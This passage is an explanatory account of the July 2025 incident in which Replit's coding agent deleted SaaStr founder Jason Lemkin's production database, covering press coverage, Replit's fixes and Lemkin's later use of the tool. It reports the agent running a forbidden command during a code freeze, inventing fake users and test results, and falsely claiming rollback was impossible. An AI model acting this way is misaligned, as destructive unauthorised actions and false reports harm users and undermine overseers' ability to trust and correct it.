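Stebbings's podcast gave the experiment more prominence after Lemkin reported the deletion. 20VC (2025) released an episode with Lemkin on 17 July, the day before his report, and spent at least the first 21 minutes on the fate of Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI had failed to buy. The 20VC episode a week later opened with the question "Did Jason Just Kill Replit?" This is consistent with the experiment having mostly interested people around Lemkin until it went wrong, but the evidence is weak, because the Windsurf deal was big news in the week of the first episode and would probably have led the show anyway.

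Later articles can make the early audience look bigger than it was. On 21 July, The Register quoted Lemkin's posts of 12 and 17 July at length, and on 27 July Rebholz retold the whole affair day by day. Both articles show that the posts were public and easy to find, but not that many people read them at the time. Lemkin's claim in the SaaStr workshop of "millions of views across Reddit, Twitter" was about the failure, and it doesn't tell us how many people saw the posts, since one person can view a post several times.

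Lemkin had a large professional audience. According to Replit's customer story, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, SaaStr has a community of more than 50,000 founders and investors who attend its events. That figure doesn't show how many of them read his July thread.

### Why the posts were easy to pass on

The thread was unusually easy to join late. Lemkin numbered the days, so newcomers could see how far the experiment had got, and he had said what would count as success and put the odds at 50/50. People with no interest in code could still argue about how much he was spending. He also posted screenshots of the agent's replies, so readers could judge its wording for themselves, though he chose which replies they saw.

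Readers needed even less background to understand the deletion post. It was one sentence long, named Replit's account and reported that the tool "goes rogue during a code freeze". Lemkin then asked the agent to rate the severity of what it had done on a 100-point scale, and it answered 95. That rating is no more reliable than the agent's confessions, but it made a good headline figure, and Tom's Hardware, Slashdot and Rebholz all repeated it.

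### The deletion and Replit's response

Lemkin found the database empty while working overnight on 17–18 July. Unsure at first what had happened, he posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it since his last session. When he pressed the agent to explain why a batch job had failed, it replied that it had run a database command without permission during the code freeze (which Replit had no means of enforcing), and that records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies were gone. It said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. Masad later confirmed the deletion, but the agent is the only source for its explanation. Fortune also quoted the agent as saying it had destroyed "months of work in seconds". The app was nine days old, so this can be true only of the contact records, which SaaStr may well have spent months collecting.

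The agent then told Lemkin that rollback could not restore a database and that it had destroyed every version. He believed this until 19 July, when he posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune says he recovered the data "manually", which probably means he ran the rollback himself instead of relying on the agent. He resumed work the same day, but soon found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. He concluded that the service was not ready for the non-technical customers Replit was trying to attract.

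Masad says he contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday, 18 July, as soon as he saw the post. TechTarget and California Insider date his public reply to 20 July, while Runtime dates it to Saturday, 19 July. The later date is likelier because Masad wrote that his team had been "working around the weekend". He called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and production databases, which Replit released in beta on Monday, 21 July. He said the agent had lacked access to Replit's internal documentation and that the company was fixing that too. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, and said Replit was working on a mode for planning and chat only. Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!" SaaStr's later account was less enthusiastic, noting that the planning mode would still not enforce a code freeze.

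### How the story spread, and what changed on the way

The Register published its story three days after the deletion post and noted that none of Replit's company accounts had addressed the matter. This doesn't contradict Masad's reply, which he wrote under his own name. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* brought the Register story to a technical readership and drew 43 comments. Fortune had covered the story by 23 July, and heise online covered it in Germany. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) added a San Francisco angle on 26 July, relying partly on PCMag. Lemkin told his workshop that even The Economist had noticed.

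Some coverage got details wrong. On 23 July, four days after Lemkin reported that rollback worked, California Insider still wrote that he could not undo the changes. SFist described the fake reports and user data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, but the agent had begun inventing people days before the deletion. Lemkin did accuse it of concealing the deletion, but he based this on its false reports about unit tests and recovery, not on the invented people.

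Two public registers of AI failures recorded the case. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the company as the party harmed in Incident 1152, which is dated 18 July and linked to five reports. Its summary says the agent "reportedly" deleted the data. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, where an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, where it might have. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* classes the case as an incident, citing "permanent data loss and operational disruption".

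The loss was not permanent. The monitor labels this text as AI-generated, and it seems to have been written without taking the rollback into account. The classification may still be right, because Lemkin lost the use of his data for about a day and spent hours dealing with the consequences. But that harm is much smaller than a permanent loss, and the app had no customers. Runtime described the deletion more proportionately, as an apparently isolated incident in which "no actual user data was harmed". The difference matters to anyone who counts entries in these registers to measure how often AI agents do damage.

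### A warning or a storm in a teacup

The specialists TechTarget interviewed took the deletion seriously but didn't expect it to change the industry's direction. Matthew Flug of the research firm IDC didn't think it would stop vibe coding, but called it a "shot across the bow" that should make people reconsider how far they trusted agents. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, thought the problem was common to every company offering such tools. She thought AI could get short, well-defined tasks right but was not yet up to real enterprise work. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester said organisations should not depend on the AI's own guardrails and should apply the controls that professional developers already know.

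Others asked why Replit had not applied those controls itself. Runtime found it unclear how the company had failed to anticipate the problem, since changing a production database is risky even for the best professionals. A reader of Tom's Hardware asked why the AI had access to production databases at all. This seems the right complaint about a product sold to people who could not program.

The Stack was far less sympathetic to Lemkin. It thought "production" a grand word for a pet project, suggested that he had failed to read the manual, and called the affair "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup". The manual did describe rollback correctly, but Lemkin had asked the product's own assistant, as a beginner reasonably might do first, and it confidently gave him the opposite answer.

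The Stack also asked whether Lemkin was provoking people for attention, which is harder to dismiss. He runs a business that depends on an audience, and his request that the agent score its own catastrophe looks made for sharing. A wish for attention may explain how he told the story, but it doesn't explain the deletion, which Masad confirmed. The "teacup" remark also understates the scale of the problem. Lemkin's app was small, but Replit was offering the same shared database setup to customers whose apps had real users, and it considered the problem serious enough to start changing that setup within three days.

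### What Lemkin did next

Lemkin had written that he would never trust Replit again, but he was using it again by 19 July. On 22 July he explained that other platforms would not be much better and that he now knew this one. He told Fortune that if he had known then what he had since learned, "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database and found it was wrong. On the 20VC podcast that week, according to SaaStr's summary, he said that agents "cannot be left alone with production data".

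After the deletion, Lemkin became more careful about what he risked. SaaStr's new homepage ran on Replit, but he kept more than ten years of articles on the old WordPress site because he would not trust any vibe coding platform with them. According to SaaStr, after about 100 days he was also limiting himself to an hour and a half to two hours a day, down from about 11 before the deletion.

The number of finished apps rose from three in the first 30 days of that effort to nine after 100 days and more than ten after 125, which would be about mid-November 2025. Some were modest, such as the "AI Mentor", which answers founders' questions and took two days to build because it put a new page around a chatbot SaaStr already had. Among the more substantial apps is one that scores the roughly 4,000 applications SaaStr receives each year to speak at its events, work for which it had paid an agency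 at least $200,000 a year. *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit* presents this as an annual saving, though the agency had already quit.

Lemkin's usage figures call for more caution. In late 2025, SaaStr (2025) reported more than 750,000 uses across all the apps, including over 275,000 startup valuations a month. By spring 2026, SaaStr's *The Rise of the N=1 App* put the total at more than 850,000. At the earlier rate, the valuation calculator alone would have added those 100,000 uses in about 11 days, so either its traffic had fallen steeply or he was quoting an old total. The late-2025 article gave SaaStr.ai 500,000 users in 45 days, but Replit's customer story gives just over 30,000 a month, so he was probably counting uses as users. The apps clearly worked and people used them, but the number of users is uncertain.

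By then Lemkin and Replit had reasons to speak well of each other. Replit published a customer success story about him that covers the seven apps he had at the time and omits the deletion. He gave a talk at Replit about his first 125 days, and SaaStr's event site lists Replit as a top-tier "Diamond" sponsor of his May 2026 conference. Rebholz had already joked about kickbacks when Lemkin returned to the product in July. There is no evidence that Lemkin had any such tie in July beyond the promised refund, so the later ties are a reason to discount his later praise more than his original complaints.

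The original app was not on the list. Some weeks after the deletion, Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that it "still hasn't shipped". He said its core functions worked, but he could not properly implement the security it needed. In Replit's customer story he sounded ready to try again, and promised to finish the community-matching project he had wanted since 2013. SaaStr launched a matching service on 25 October 2025, but Product Hunt's *SaaStr AI VC Matchmaking* (2025) describes a tool that reads pitch decks and pairs founders with investors, whereas the July app was about executives.

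Neither of SaaStr's 2026 articles about its apps and agents mentions a release of the July app. Lemkin may have had less reason to finish it. According to SaaStr's *A Deep Dive with the Replit Team on Our Agents* (2026), a marketing agent he had built on Replit went through all 8,000 attendees of the May conference and worked out whom each should meet. He wrote that it "destroyed our matching software".
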